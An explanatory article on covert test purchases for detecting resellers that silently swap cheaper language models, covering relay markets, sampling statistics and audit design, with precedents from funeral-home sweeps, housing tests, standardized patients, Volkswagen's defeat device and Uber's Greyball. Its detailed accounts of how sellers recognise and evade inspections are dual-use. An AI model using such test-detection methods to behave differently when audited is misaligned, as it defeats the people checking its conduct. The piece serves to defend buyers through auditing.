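# Covert Test Purchases of AI Model Endpoints: Detecting Silent Model Substitution by Resellers

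## Resold model access and why the buyer cannot see which model answers

A large language model writes text in reply to text, and most software that uses one reaches it over the internet. The software sends its request to an endpoint, a network address for a named model, and the customer pays for the amount of text sent and received. The company running the endpoint may not have developed the model. Resellers offer access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others, and a reseller can charge for one model while supplying a cheaper one. A covert test purchase is a way to detect this. The tester opens an ordinary account, sends requests meant to look like any customer's, and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The idea comes from consumer protection, where inspectors buy goods as ordinary shoppers and send them to a laboratory. Buyers of model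 access need a similar check because they have few other ways to tell which model answered.

### One request and its reply

Suppose a programmer has written a tool that summarizes contracts and wants it to use Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. The tool sends the reseller the model's name, the contract, any standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and settings such as randomness. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at a relay, the usual word for a reseller that passes requests on. Encryption protects the request only until it reaches the relay, which decrypts it, chooses an upstream service (upstream means toward the model) and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. Between the two connections, the relay holds the plain text, so it can add instructions, change the settings, ask for a different model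 or edit the reply. None of these changes affects the security of the customer's own connection.

Reselling model access takes little special skill. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 11 of the 17 unofficial resellers they identified ran on open-source packages, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. The operator loads the package with API keys, the passwords that tie requests to a paying account. For each request, the software picks a key, forwards the request, returns the response, and deducts the usage times a multiplier set by the operator from the customer's balance. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *KeyPooling* that the model name in the request is only an alias, which the relay maps to a provider. The software does not force the model that answers to match that alias.

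The programmer gets back the summary, a field containing a model name, and a count of tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write, and sellers bill by the token. Some endpoints also return a code named "system_fingerprint", which typically changes when the underlying model does, and a count of input tokens that the provider had already processed and cached. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. A few endpoints also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it wrote. A survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned these for the top 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

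Everything the buyer sees passes through the reseller, who can easily rewrite the model name. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. When Cai and colleagues used a hidden instruction to tell three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models became much less accurate at naming themselves.

### Who resells models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Companies such as Together.ai host these open-weight models as a business. Such a host runs the model on its own machines, so no upstream supplier could be responsible for a substitution. The host may be tempted to load a smaller or more compressed model instead.

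Disclosed routing platforms own no models and pass each request to one of several named providers. Sun and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, the best known, which reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. Much of a router's appeal is that it can pick a cheaper or faster provider and redirect requests when one is down. Customers can also exclude providers in advance.

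Zhang and colleagues coined the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access to proprietary models, whose weights the developer does not release, without a documented route to them. By their criteria, the service uses its own credentials instead of the customer's, does not publish where requests go, and gets around the developer's regional limits. They excluded OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because both disclose their channels. Of the 17 shadow APIs they found, individuals without verifiable identities ran 15, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Customers included scientists, as the 17 endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers.

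The term "relay" applies to sellers in more than one of these groups. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, and half charged at least as much as the developer, so the term alone does not imply a discount or an illicit source.

### The relay market in 2026

Low-priced resellers mainly serve customers in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell. Qian (2026), *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, gives the fullest independent account of the trade. At the top of the supply chain, merchants register accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and payment cards bought from other specialists. Relays, known as "transfer stations", then spread requests over a pool of accounts and replace those that the developer bans. Their customers are programmers, companies, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell on. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. The trade is not well hidden. Six of the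 roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

Qian puts the usual price at 70 to 90 percent below the official one. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, reports median discounts of 94 to 98 percent, but only for the ten cheapest of 49 relays. He also writes for Vectoral, a company with a commercial interest in the problem. Qian's range is therefore the safer estimate of what an ordinary buyer pays.

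Resellers can often charge a tenth of the list price without substituting models. They harvest the free credit that comes with new accounts, resell unused quota, exploit corporate and educational discounts, or divide one $200 flat-rate subscription among many users. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a report in the Chinese business press, adds wholesale supply from authorized agents, company keys that employees resell on the side, and subsidies. It cites Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, who opened a relay in May and promised at least 100,000 yuan a day to hold prices down. Qian also reports claims by Chinese developers that some relays make their real profit by selling customers' prompts and answers as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is. A steep discount is therefore a reason to test a relay, but it is poor evidence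 that the relay substitutes models.

Buyers use resellers for ordinary reasons. Many cannot open an account with the developer or have no foreign credit card. Others use too little to justify a monthly subscription, or want one key and one bill for models from several companies. The single key and bill attract customers everywhere, whether the reseller charges full price or offers a discount.

### What a seller gains by substituting

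*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices that developers charged on September 18, 2026, which can be used to estimate roughly how much a swap is worth. The table uses output prices, in dollars per million tokens, and assumes that the seller pays the list price for whichever model it uses.

| Form of substitution | Claimed model | Substitute | Output price | Saving |
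|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | $10.00 → $0.50 | 95% |
| Smaller sibling | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $20.00 → $10.00 | 50% |
| Another family | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 | $20.00 → $4.40 | 78% |
| Older release | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | $4.40 → $4.40 | none |
| Older release | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.50 → $1.20 | a loss |
| Mixture | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna for a quarter of requests | $10.00 → $7.63 on average | 24% |

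At these prices, the older releases are no cheaper than the current model, although people who suspect a seller of passing off last year's model usually assume that it costs less. A seller would need some other reason to substitute an older model, such as leftover credit that works only for that model or servers already running it.

Two other forms of substitution have no list price. One is a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 70 gigabytes at 8, so a host can run the quantized copy on fewer or cheaper chips. Resellers that run the model themselves can save money this way, but a relay that buys finished answers hardly can.

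A seller can also switch off reasoning, the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer, which developers bill as output. If a model would write 2,700 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer, suppressing the reasoning saves the seller nine tenths of the output cost. Not every model allows this. When Wu and colleagues asked the developers' own endpoints to turn reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 still returned a reasoning block and GPT-6 Astra rejected the setting. A relay that buys access to these models could still request less reasoning effort.

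Mixtures, in which the substitute answers only some requests, matter most for testing. The substitution rate, ρ, is the share of requests the substitute answers. If the claimed model costs the seller *c* per request and the substitute costs *s*, the seller saves a fraction ρ(1 − *s*/*c*) of its costs. A low ρ saves the seller less but is much harder to detect, as the arithmetic below shows.

List prices overstate the financial motive some sellers have to substitute a cheaper model. A relay whose Claude accounts cost almost nothing saves little money by sending requests to GLM, but it does save quota, which is limited and which Anthropic can cut off at any time by banning accounts. Such a relay may well deliver real Claude when it has enough quota and another model when quota runs low.

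### Why one answer settles nothing

A model can give different replies to the same question because its replies are generated by sampling. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Asked to name one of three colors, a model might answer blue with probability 0.6, red with 0.3 and green with 0.1. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probability of blue rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5, drops to 0.47 at 2, and approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero.

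For a tester, then, a model is a probability distribution over answers, P(*y*|*x*): for each prompt *x*, a probability for every possible answer *y*. A seller who mixes two models produces a blend of their distributions,

P(*y*|*x*) = (1 − ρ) P_claimed(*y*|*x*) + ρ P_substitute(*y*|*x*).

Suppose the advertised model answers "blue" 60 percent of the time and the substitute does so 20 percent of the time. If the substitute handles a quarter of the requests, the customer sees "blue" at a rate of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. A single answer can't reveal the substitution, because each model sometimes answers "blue" and sometimes "red".

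Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the token probabilities. The log-probability of "blue" is ln 0.6, or −0.51. Logarithms are convenient because multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.3, and their log-probabilities, −0.51 and −0.69, add up to −1.20, which is ln 0.3. If an endpoint returns log-probabilities, the tester can read from one reply a number that would otherwise take hundreds of draws to estimate.

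Without them, the tester has to count answers and compare the count with what the null hypothesis predicts. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the tester holds until the data make it untenable, in this case that the endpoint's answers follow the claimed model's distribution. Suppose the tester asks the color question 100 times. An endpoint serving the claimed model should return "blue" about 60 times, give or take five, and the tester decides beforehand to flag any endpoint that returns it 51 times or fewer. An endpoint serving the claimed model will fall that low by chance in about 4 percent of tests. The tester should choose this false-alarm rate carefully, because each false alarm accuses an honest business.

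Power is the probability that the test flags an endpoint that substitutes models. If the substitute answers every request, the rule above catches it almost always. At ρ = 0.25 the power is 62 percent, and at ρ = 0.10 it is 18 percent, so a seller who swaps one request in ten passes about four times out of five. With 1,000 questions and a cutoff of 574, the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent and the power at ρ = 0.10 rises to 82 percent. The example makes the tester's job easier by assuming that the honest rate of 60 percent is known exactly, but real tests do use questions this simple. Miao and colleagues ask models to pick from short lists of options, because different models favor different options.

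### Honest faults that look the same

Suppose the endpoint runs the right model at temperature 2 while the tester's trusted copy runs at 1. Blue then comes up 47 percent of the time, and the 100-question rule flags this honest seller in about 80 percent of tests. Temperature is one of several things that legitimately vary. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting partial substitution, also lists repetition penalties and default instructions that the provider adds to every request. A relay may also convert formats or reuse stored answers, and its customer may have agreed to a fallback model for busy periods.

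Load balancing, which spreads requests over many machines, can cause a subtler form of substitution. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under strain may send requests to a less busy variant of the model, perhaps one with different fine-tuning. The provider may mean no harm, but the customer still doesn't get the model that was advertised.

Even a developer can do this by accident. In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain about its answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that the trouble looked at first like normal variation, until Anthropic traced it to three infrastructure bugs. According to Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?*, one bug involved a routine load balancer change on August 29 that sent many short conversations to servers meant for very long ones, and the misrouted share peaked at about 16 percent. Because a conversation tended to stay on the server where it began,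 one customer could get almost nothing but degraded replies while another noticed nothing. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. But to an outside tester, an endpoint that answers strangely 16 percent of the time looks much like one with ρ = 0.16.

The reseller itself may not know that the model was swapped, because relays buy from other relays. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements by Ji and colleagues at 39 reseller endpoints that found shared access to upstream caches, a sign of common suppliers that the customer never sees. If one of those suppliers swaps the model, every relay that buys from it delivers the substitute under its own name, and the reply does not show where in the chain the swap took place.

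## How covert test purchases work, and how sellers have recognised them

Consumer inspectors were testing sellers in secret long before anyone sold access to a language model. The practice is usually called mystery shopping or test shopping, and inspectors use it mostly where customers can't judge what they received. For example, mourners rarely know which documents a funeral home owes them, and a patient can't tell whether a cough called for an X-ray. People who don't know they were shortchanged don't complain, so an agency that waits for complaints learns little. An inspector posing as a customer can find out directly.

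The method has five parts. The tester must pass as a customer. The tester follows a script that sets out what to ask for and how to answer the seller's likely questions, so that differences in the results come from the sellers rather than the testers. The tester then compares the result with a reference standard for what an honest seller would have supplied. Depending on the trade, this may be a legal rule, a medical guideline or how a second buyer was treated. The tester keeps a record that someone else can check later, and repeats the visit, because one visit shows only how the seller treated one customer on one day.

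### Undercover inspections of funeral homes

The US Funeral Rule, fully in force since 1984, requires funeral homes to give customers an itemized price list at the start of any in-person discussion of arrangements. For ten years the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforced the rule by working from complaints, and it brought 41 penalty cases. In *Funeral-Related Industries* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only 152 complaints about funerals and burials among the 46,091 in the FTC's database for fiscal year 1998. Officials attributed the low number to grief, embarrassment and ignorance of the rule. However, a 1987 FTC survey of recent customers found only 36 percent compliance with two of the rule's main requirements.

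In October 1994 the agency switched to what it called sweeps. The testers were FTC staff, state investigators and volunteers, including members of AARP, an association of older Americans. They visited funeral homes in a chosen area and posed as customers starting to arrange a funeral. At first they checked only whether each home gave them the price list on time. Later sweeps also checked for the separate casket and burial vault price lists, and then for false statements about embalming. By September 1998 the testers had visited 958 homes, 4.3 percent of the country's 22,300.

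The tester only has to check whether the funeral home hands over its price list at the right moment, so nobody has to estimate what an honest home would have done. But a tester who leaves without buying a funeral cannot check whether customers pay the listed prices, or whether the home supplies the itemized final statement that the rule also requires.

In 2017 the FTC found that 29 of 134 funeral homes in 11 states failed to disclose prices as required. The results varied by area, from none of 19 homes in Fort Wayne, Indiana, to seven of 15 in Lansing, Michigan. First-time offenders could enter a training program run by the funeral directors' association and make a payment to the Treasury instead of risking a penalty of up to $40,654 per violation, and every offender chose the program. Since 1996 the agency had inspected nearly 3,200 homes and referred 559 to the program.

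These figures don't give a national failure rate, because the FTC picked areas partly by where it and its partners had staff to spare. *Funeral-Related Industries* reports that the agency tested no homes in New England in 1997 or 1998. The auditors also rejected the agency's claim that compliance had risen from 36 percent to about 90. The 1987 survey asked bereaved customers whether they remembered the home *showing* them a price list, while the inspectors recorded whether the home *gave* them one, so nobody could tell from the two results how much the behavior had changed.

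The auditors criticised the FTC's records even more strongly. The FTC could not produce files for 36 of the 292 homes it had tested in fiscal year 1997. Another 91 files from that year and the next lacked the price list the tester should have brought back, because two regional offices had not kept the lists. The agency took no action against 104 of the 168 homes with a possible violation, and its files often contained no reason. One official suggested that a reviewer might have questioned the tester and concluded that the home had complied, but if so, no one had written that down. According to a follow-up by GAO, the FTC later required its staff to describe each violation in detail, explain each decision in writing and review every file twice.

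A telephone sweep in 2023 corrected some of these weaknesses. FTC staff selected 278 funeral providers at random from large, medium-sized and small urban areas and called each up to six times, three during business hours and three outside them. They failed to get a price from 21 providers during business hours and from 73 after hours. Repeated calls also showed that at least 37 providers quoted different prices for the same service on different calls, which a single call would have missed. The FTC sent warning letters to 39 funeral homes.

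Repetition matters most when a seller mistreats only some customers. Suppose a home withholds the price list from one customer in five, at random. Its chance of passing a single visit is 0.8, but its chance of passing all five of five separate visits is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and for ten visits it is about 0.11.

### Paired testing for housing discrimination

A rental agent may lawfully tell one caller about three apartments and another about eight, so a single tester's answer can't be checked against a fixed rule. Paired testing therefore uses two testers, one white and one from a minority, who present the same income, family size and housing needs and ask about the same advertised home. Each separately records what the agent told and showed them, and the minority tester's treatment is compared with the white tester's.

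The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has commissioned national studies of this kind about once a decade since the late 1970s. In the fourth, the Urban Institute's 2012 *Housing Discrimination* study, testers made more than 8,000 paired visits in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents seldom refused to meet anyone, but Black renters learned of 11.4 percent fewer available units than their white partners and saw 4.2 percent fewer. Among buyers, the gaps were 17.0 and 17.7 percent. A Black tester working alone could not have noticed the difference, because it took a comparison with the partner's visit to reveal the units the agent had left out.

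One pair of testers is weak evidence, because a landlord can treat two equal applicants differently by accident. Someone may rent the apartment between the two visits, or a different agent may be on duty. Researchers therefore report a net measure: the share of pairs in which the white tester did better minus the share in which the minority tester did. If the white tester did better in 30 percent of pairs and the minority tester in 20 percent, the net measure is 10 points. Subtracting removes the effect of accidents that favor each tester equally often. It also cancels real discrimination when some agents favor white customers and others favor minority customers, so the net measure tends to understate how often discrimination happens.

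The choice of testers can have the same effect. A script that makes testers comparable with each other can make them less like the customers they represent. HUD relays the study's caution that its minority testers presented better qualifications than minority homeseekers have in most markets, which could make the results too favorable.

### Unannounced patients, and the doctors who spotted them

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when the person under test notices the test. A standardized patient is a healthy person who learns to present one illness in the same way to many doctors. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) explains the advantages over watching real consultations. An observer doesn't know what is wrong with a real patient and so can't judge the treatment, whereas researchers who send a standardized patient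 chose the illness and know the right response in advance. Every doctor also faces the same case, so none looks worse merely for having sicker patients.

The preparation is laborious. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from China, India, Kenya and South Africa in which local people trained for several weeks to play a single case. They memorized an opening sentence about a persistent cough, answers to the questions a doctor was likely to ask, and a family and work history. Shortly after leaving the clinic, they filled in a structured questionnaire about everything the doctor had asked, examined and prescribed. In an earlier trial, such questionnaires agreed well with hidden audio recordings. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* describes a study in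 Pakistan that trained 32 members of the public, rather than professional actors, over two months and sent 23 of them out.

Secrecy greatly changes the result. In Delhi and in China, researchers returned openly to the same doctors some weeks after the covert visits and described a patient with identical symptoms. Daniels and colleagues report that the share of doctors who chose a chest X-ray or a sputum test was 47 percentage points higher in China and 62 points higher in Delhi than during the covert visits. This suggests that many doctors had known what to do for the disguised patient but had not done it.

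Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011), in *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, found a similar gap between two different groups. They compared 111 qualified internists who received covert visits with 59 final-year medical students who knew that their patients were actors. Both groups saw the same actors and cases, but the internists' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. This comparison is weaker because the internists were also treating real patients in their own practices, while the students were in a test center.

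In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004) sent actors who played problem drinkers to 56 trainee doctors in Canada, and the trainees recognized them on 45 of 104 visits. The usual giveaways were that the actor "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's other patients. Trainees scored substantially higher on the visits where they recognized the actor. The gap also appeared when the researchers compared each trainee's recognized visits with the same trainee's unrecognized ones, which suggests that recognition itself improved their work and that the gap did not arise simply because better doctors spotted more actors.

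These trainees had met standardized patients before, which probably raised the rate. In a larger American trial, 18 actors made 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in 2003 and 2004, and the researchers asked the doctors about their suspicions within two weeks. The doctors had been certain about 5 percent of the visits and had felt some degree of suspicion about 23.6 percent. They had correctly identified the actor before or during the visit in 12.8 percent. Highly suspicious doctors referred the actor to a mental health specialist more often but prescribed antidepressants at the same rate as the others. A test that is detected can therefore still measure some things correctly, but testers can learn which ones only by asking about suspicion.

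Some studies do too little to find out whether their testers were detected. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online doctors in China, reported a detection rate of zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion, but a doctor who suspects a test has little reason to tell the tester. The study's record of the exchanges was better than most, since the ten testers saved screenshots and did not have to rely on memory.

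Timing can also distort results. Kwan and colleagues randomly assigned covert visits in Mumbai to morning or evening hours and found that doctors handled the same cases worse in the evening. A tester who always came in the morning would have overrated those clinics. Researchers have validated the method only for single visits. A doctor who sees the same actor repeatedly has more chances to notice something odd, and nobody has measured how quickly that happens.

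### The legal power to buy under a cover identity

A public authority generally needs a legal basis to deceive a business. In the European Union, Regulation 2017/2394 provides one. The regulation has applied since January 17, 2020, and governs how national consumer authorities cooperate against cross-border infringements. Article 9 lists the minimum powers that every member state must give these authorities, including the power to make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary, to detect infringements and obtain evidence. The authorities may also inspect, observe, study, take apart or test what they bought.

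The article covers services, so it applies to sales without a physical product, such as paid access to a model. Article 10 lets each state decide whether an authority may use the power on its own or must ask a court first. For physical products, Regulation 2019/1020 gives market inspectors a similar power to acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Private testers have none of these powers and can only buy as ordinary customers, under the seller's terms.

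Under the US Fair Housing Act, a tester who is lied to about whether housing is available can sue even if she never intended to rent. The Supreme Court held this in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), where an agent had told a Black tester that no apartments were available and had told her white counterpart that some were. The Court reasoned that the Act gave the Black tester a right to truthful information regardless of her intent. The white tester had been told the truth and could not sue on that ground.

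Sellers may see through a false name even when the tester has a legal right to use it. Funeral homes and family doctors had only their own impressions to help them spot testers. Volkswagen and Uber used software to look for tests and fooled regulators for years.

### Volkswagen and the emissions laboratory

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published second-by-second schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results from different cars comparable, but it also gives every manufacturer an exact description of the test.

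Volkswagen used that description. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 18, 2015, software in the company's diesel cars tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test procedure, the car ran its emission controls in full. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration", and its nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the legal limit. Steering helps distinguish a test from normal driving because a car on rollers can cover miles with the wheel barely moving, which almost never happens on a road.

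Measurements on the road exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in ordinary driving with portable instruments, expecting to show that American diesels were clean and that Europe could learn from them. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed laboratory tests on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The third car, a BMW, stayed mostly within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or to claim that no diesel meets a laboratory limit in traffic.

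The gap alone did not prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. The California regulator then tested the updated cars on the road and in the laboratory, where it repeated one portion of the standard schedule. Emissions started low and rose as the repetitions continued, even though the driving got no harder, so a small departure from the standard schedule had been enough to expose the behavior in the laboratory. The EPA and the California regulator then refused to approve the 2016 models until the company explained itself, and in September 2015 it admitted that the software existed.

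Recognising tests also caused trouble for Volkswagen. According to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 guilty plea, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much strain on the parts. They improved the detection by adding a function that relied on the steering wheel's angle, and the company installed it during routine service in cars already on the road. A seller who mistakes customers for testers gives them the expensive treatment too, and so has a reason to keep refining how it recognises testers.

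### Uber's Greyball and the inspector's account

In Portland, Oregon, and several other places, the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers before the authorities allowed it. Officials tried to collect evidence by ordering rides themselves. An inspector's ride request looks much like anyone else's, so Uber checked who was making the request.

Isaac (2017) described the program, known as Greyball, in the New York Times investigation *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, drawing on internal documents and the accounts of four current and former employees. Staff drew a boundary on the map around government offices and watched for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app inside it. They also checked whether a payment card was linked to an institution such as a police credit union. Because agencies tended to buy cheap phones for their stings, employees went to local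 electronics shops and noted the device numbers of the cheapest models on sale. If they were still unsure, they searched social media for the person's name.

Once Uber had tagged an account, the app showed its owner cars that did not exist or no cars at all. If a driver accepted a tagged user by mistake, the company could phone the driver and end the trip. In late 2014 Erich England, a Portland code inspector, tried to hail Uber cars as part of a sting. He saw cars on his screen, but the few drivers who accepted soon canceled, which he could have put down to a busy evening. Portland's transportation bureau later found that Uber had tagged the accounts of 16 officials in the city and refused 29 of their ride requests.

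The program stayed secret until employees exposed it, more than two years after those failed requests. Uber at first defended Greyball as protection against fraud, competitors and people who might harm its drivers, then announced that it would no longer use the software against local regulators.

The Portland inspectors had a reason to look further that the emissions laboratories lacked, because a tagged Uber account had ride after ride canceled, whereas a Volkswagen in test mode passed cleanly. The inspectors needed a partner, as in a housing test, to order a car from the same street corner at the same moment. The partner would have had an old account, a personal phone and no connection to the city. If the partner's cars had kept arriving while the inspector's were canceled, the city would have had good reason to suspect in 2014 that Uber was sorting its customers.

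## Making test requests look like a customer's

Uber identified Portland's inspectors by their phones, payment cards and locations, even though the rides they ordered were normal. A reseller of model access holds similar records and can also read everything its customers send. It can look for signs of testing in the account, the timing of requests, their settings and the prompts. One odd detail may be enough to expose a tester, so a covert audit has to look ordinary in all four.

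### The account

Payment details are harder to disguise than a network address. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, sorted users into regions by billing location because network locations tend to be imprecise or anonymized. A tester who routes requests through another country but pays with a university's card still gives the reseller the more useful clue.

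A reseller can also link separate test accounts to each other. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT models for free and agreed to share the transcripts. To join messages into conversations, they matched the text, the network address and the request headers, the technical details that a browser or program sends with each request. The headers rarely changed because they are usually tied to the device. A reseller could use the same method to link four accounts that pose as unrelated customers but all run one script from one office.

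A small, new account is not suspicious in itself. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one hosting platform and found that most users sent relatively few requests to a handful of models. Audits tend to cover more models. In their study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers. A small customer who tried eight models in a few days would stand out. An auditor can avoid this by giving each account one or two models and some reason to use them.

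The account matters most at a relay, where the buyer signs up directly. A host behind a router gets only the customer information that the router passes on.

### Timing and sessions

Real requests come in bursts. In the records of Nixon and colleagues, about half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and about 80 percent within ten seconds. Software must have sent many of these, because people can't type that fast. A script that sends one request every ten minutes, day and night, looks like neither a person nor a busy program.

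The coefficient of variation measures this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. Evenly spaced requests score 0, and requests that arrive at random but at a steady average rate score about 1. Most models on the platform scored above 1. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar bursts in 1.48 billion requests on another marketplace. Even for the steadiest group of models, the busiest 5 percent of seconds carried nearly 9.5 percent of the traffic.

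Traffic on the first platform peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings, Universal Time, while traffic on the second had no pronounced daily cycle because its customers live all over the world. A tester should therefore send requests during working hours in the account's billing country rather than copy a platform's average daily pattern.

Conversation length can also reveal a tester. About 41 percent of conversations in WildChat go beyond one question and answer. If an account opens 20 conversations and each has a 59 percent chance of stopping after one exchange, the chance that all 20 stop there is 0.59²⁰, or about 1 in 40,000. But programs that translate or classify text send only single requests, so a tester can also pose as one of those if the prompts fit the role.

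Spreading an audit over several accounts helps only if the accounts do not start and stop together. Nixon and colleagues found one popular model whose users became active in dense clusters, and they suggest that some people may split their traffic among accounts to get around usage limits. A reseller that wants to enforce its limits has good reason to search for such clusters, and that search may also expose the auditor's accounts.

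### Request settings

The records that Nixon and colleagues released contain timings and token counts but no temperatures, so they don't show how many customers change the default settings. An auditor is safest leaving the defaults alone.

Researchers usually send test requests that don't look like a customer's. In their shadow API audit, Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and the random seed to 42 wherever the model allowed it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used a temperature of 0.5 and cut every answer off at 30 tokens. Fixed settings make answers easier to compare, but a reseller can write a one-line rule that catches any request with the same combination. Short answers are common, with a median under 100 tokens by the end of the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, but it is unusual for an account's answers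 to keep breaking off mid-sentence at exactly 30 tokens. A request for log-probabilities may also attract attention, since someone who only wants a contract summarized has no use for them.

*API-TAIL* compared the two approaches. One set of requests used a temperature of 0.5, a limit of 30 tokens and no reasoning. The other used the settings expected of a typical user, with each provider's default sampling and answers of up to 400 tokens. The table gives the results for audits of 200 requests in which a close relative of the claimed model answered one request in ten. The false-alarm rate is the highest for any ordinary honest endpoint.

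| Claimed model | Settings | Power at ρ = 0.10 | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fixed, 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Default, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Fixed, 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

The more natural requests caught more substitution, probably because their longer answers gave the substitute more chances to write something the claimed model would not. Charges for an audit of either kind ranged from 0.7 to 15.5 cents. Scoring on one graphics processor took two minutes for the short answers and eight minutes for the long ones.

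The advantage does not always hold. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, the test detected it in 42 percent of audits with short answers and in almost none with long ones. Default settings also exposed more harmless differences. One Gemma host that used heavily compressed weights and ignored the temperature setting failed 0.9 percent of the short-answer audits and 36 percent of the long-answer ones. An auditor who can afford both kinds of request has reason to run both, from different accounts.

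### The prompt

Prompt designs differ greatly in how easily a seller can pick them out.

| Design | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Identity question | Asking which company made the model | A simple keyword filter |
| Public benchmark | Published science or law questions in a standard template | A match with the published question set |
| Repeated multiple-choice question | Five questions in 250 requests (Miao and colleagues) | Each question appears about 50 times |
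| Repeated ordinary prompt | Ten prompts, ten times each | Identical entries in the log |
| Ordinary prompts, once each | 100 prompts from WildChat (Zhu and colleagues) | A match with WildChat itself |

Identity questions are a poor choice because they are easy to spot and, as Zhu and colleagues note, cannot distinguish between sizes, versions or compressed copies of a model. Benchmark questions measure something a buyer cares about, but the seller can download them too.

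A host can detect repeated test prompts without anyone reading them. Hosts cache the text they have recently processed, and a repeated prompt matches the cached copy almost completely. Near-complete matches are also common in ordinary conversations, because each new message is sent with everything before it, but those requests get longer every time. A host can therefore pick out a repeated test prompt because its length stays the same.

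Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the repetition to the auditor's own machine. They send each of 100 prompts to the seller once, then generate 100 answers to each on a trusted local copy of the claimed model to see how unusual the seller's single answer is. With the same 100 purchased answers, their test beat one that sent ten prompts ten times each in three of the four quantization comparisons where any method worked. The test needs the claimed model's weights, so it cannot check Claude or GPT. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a seller who knows the method.

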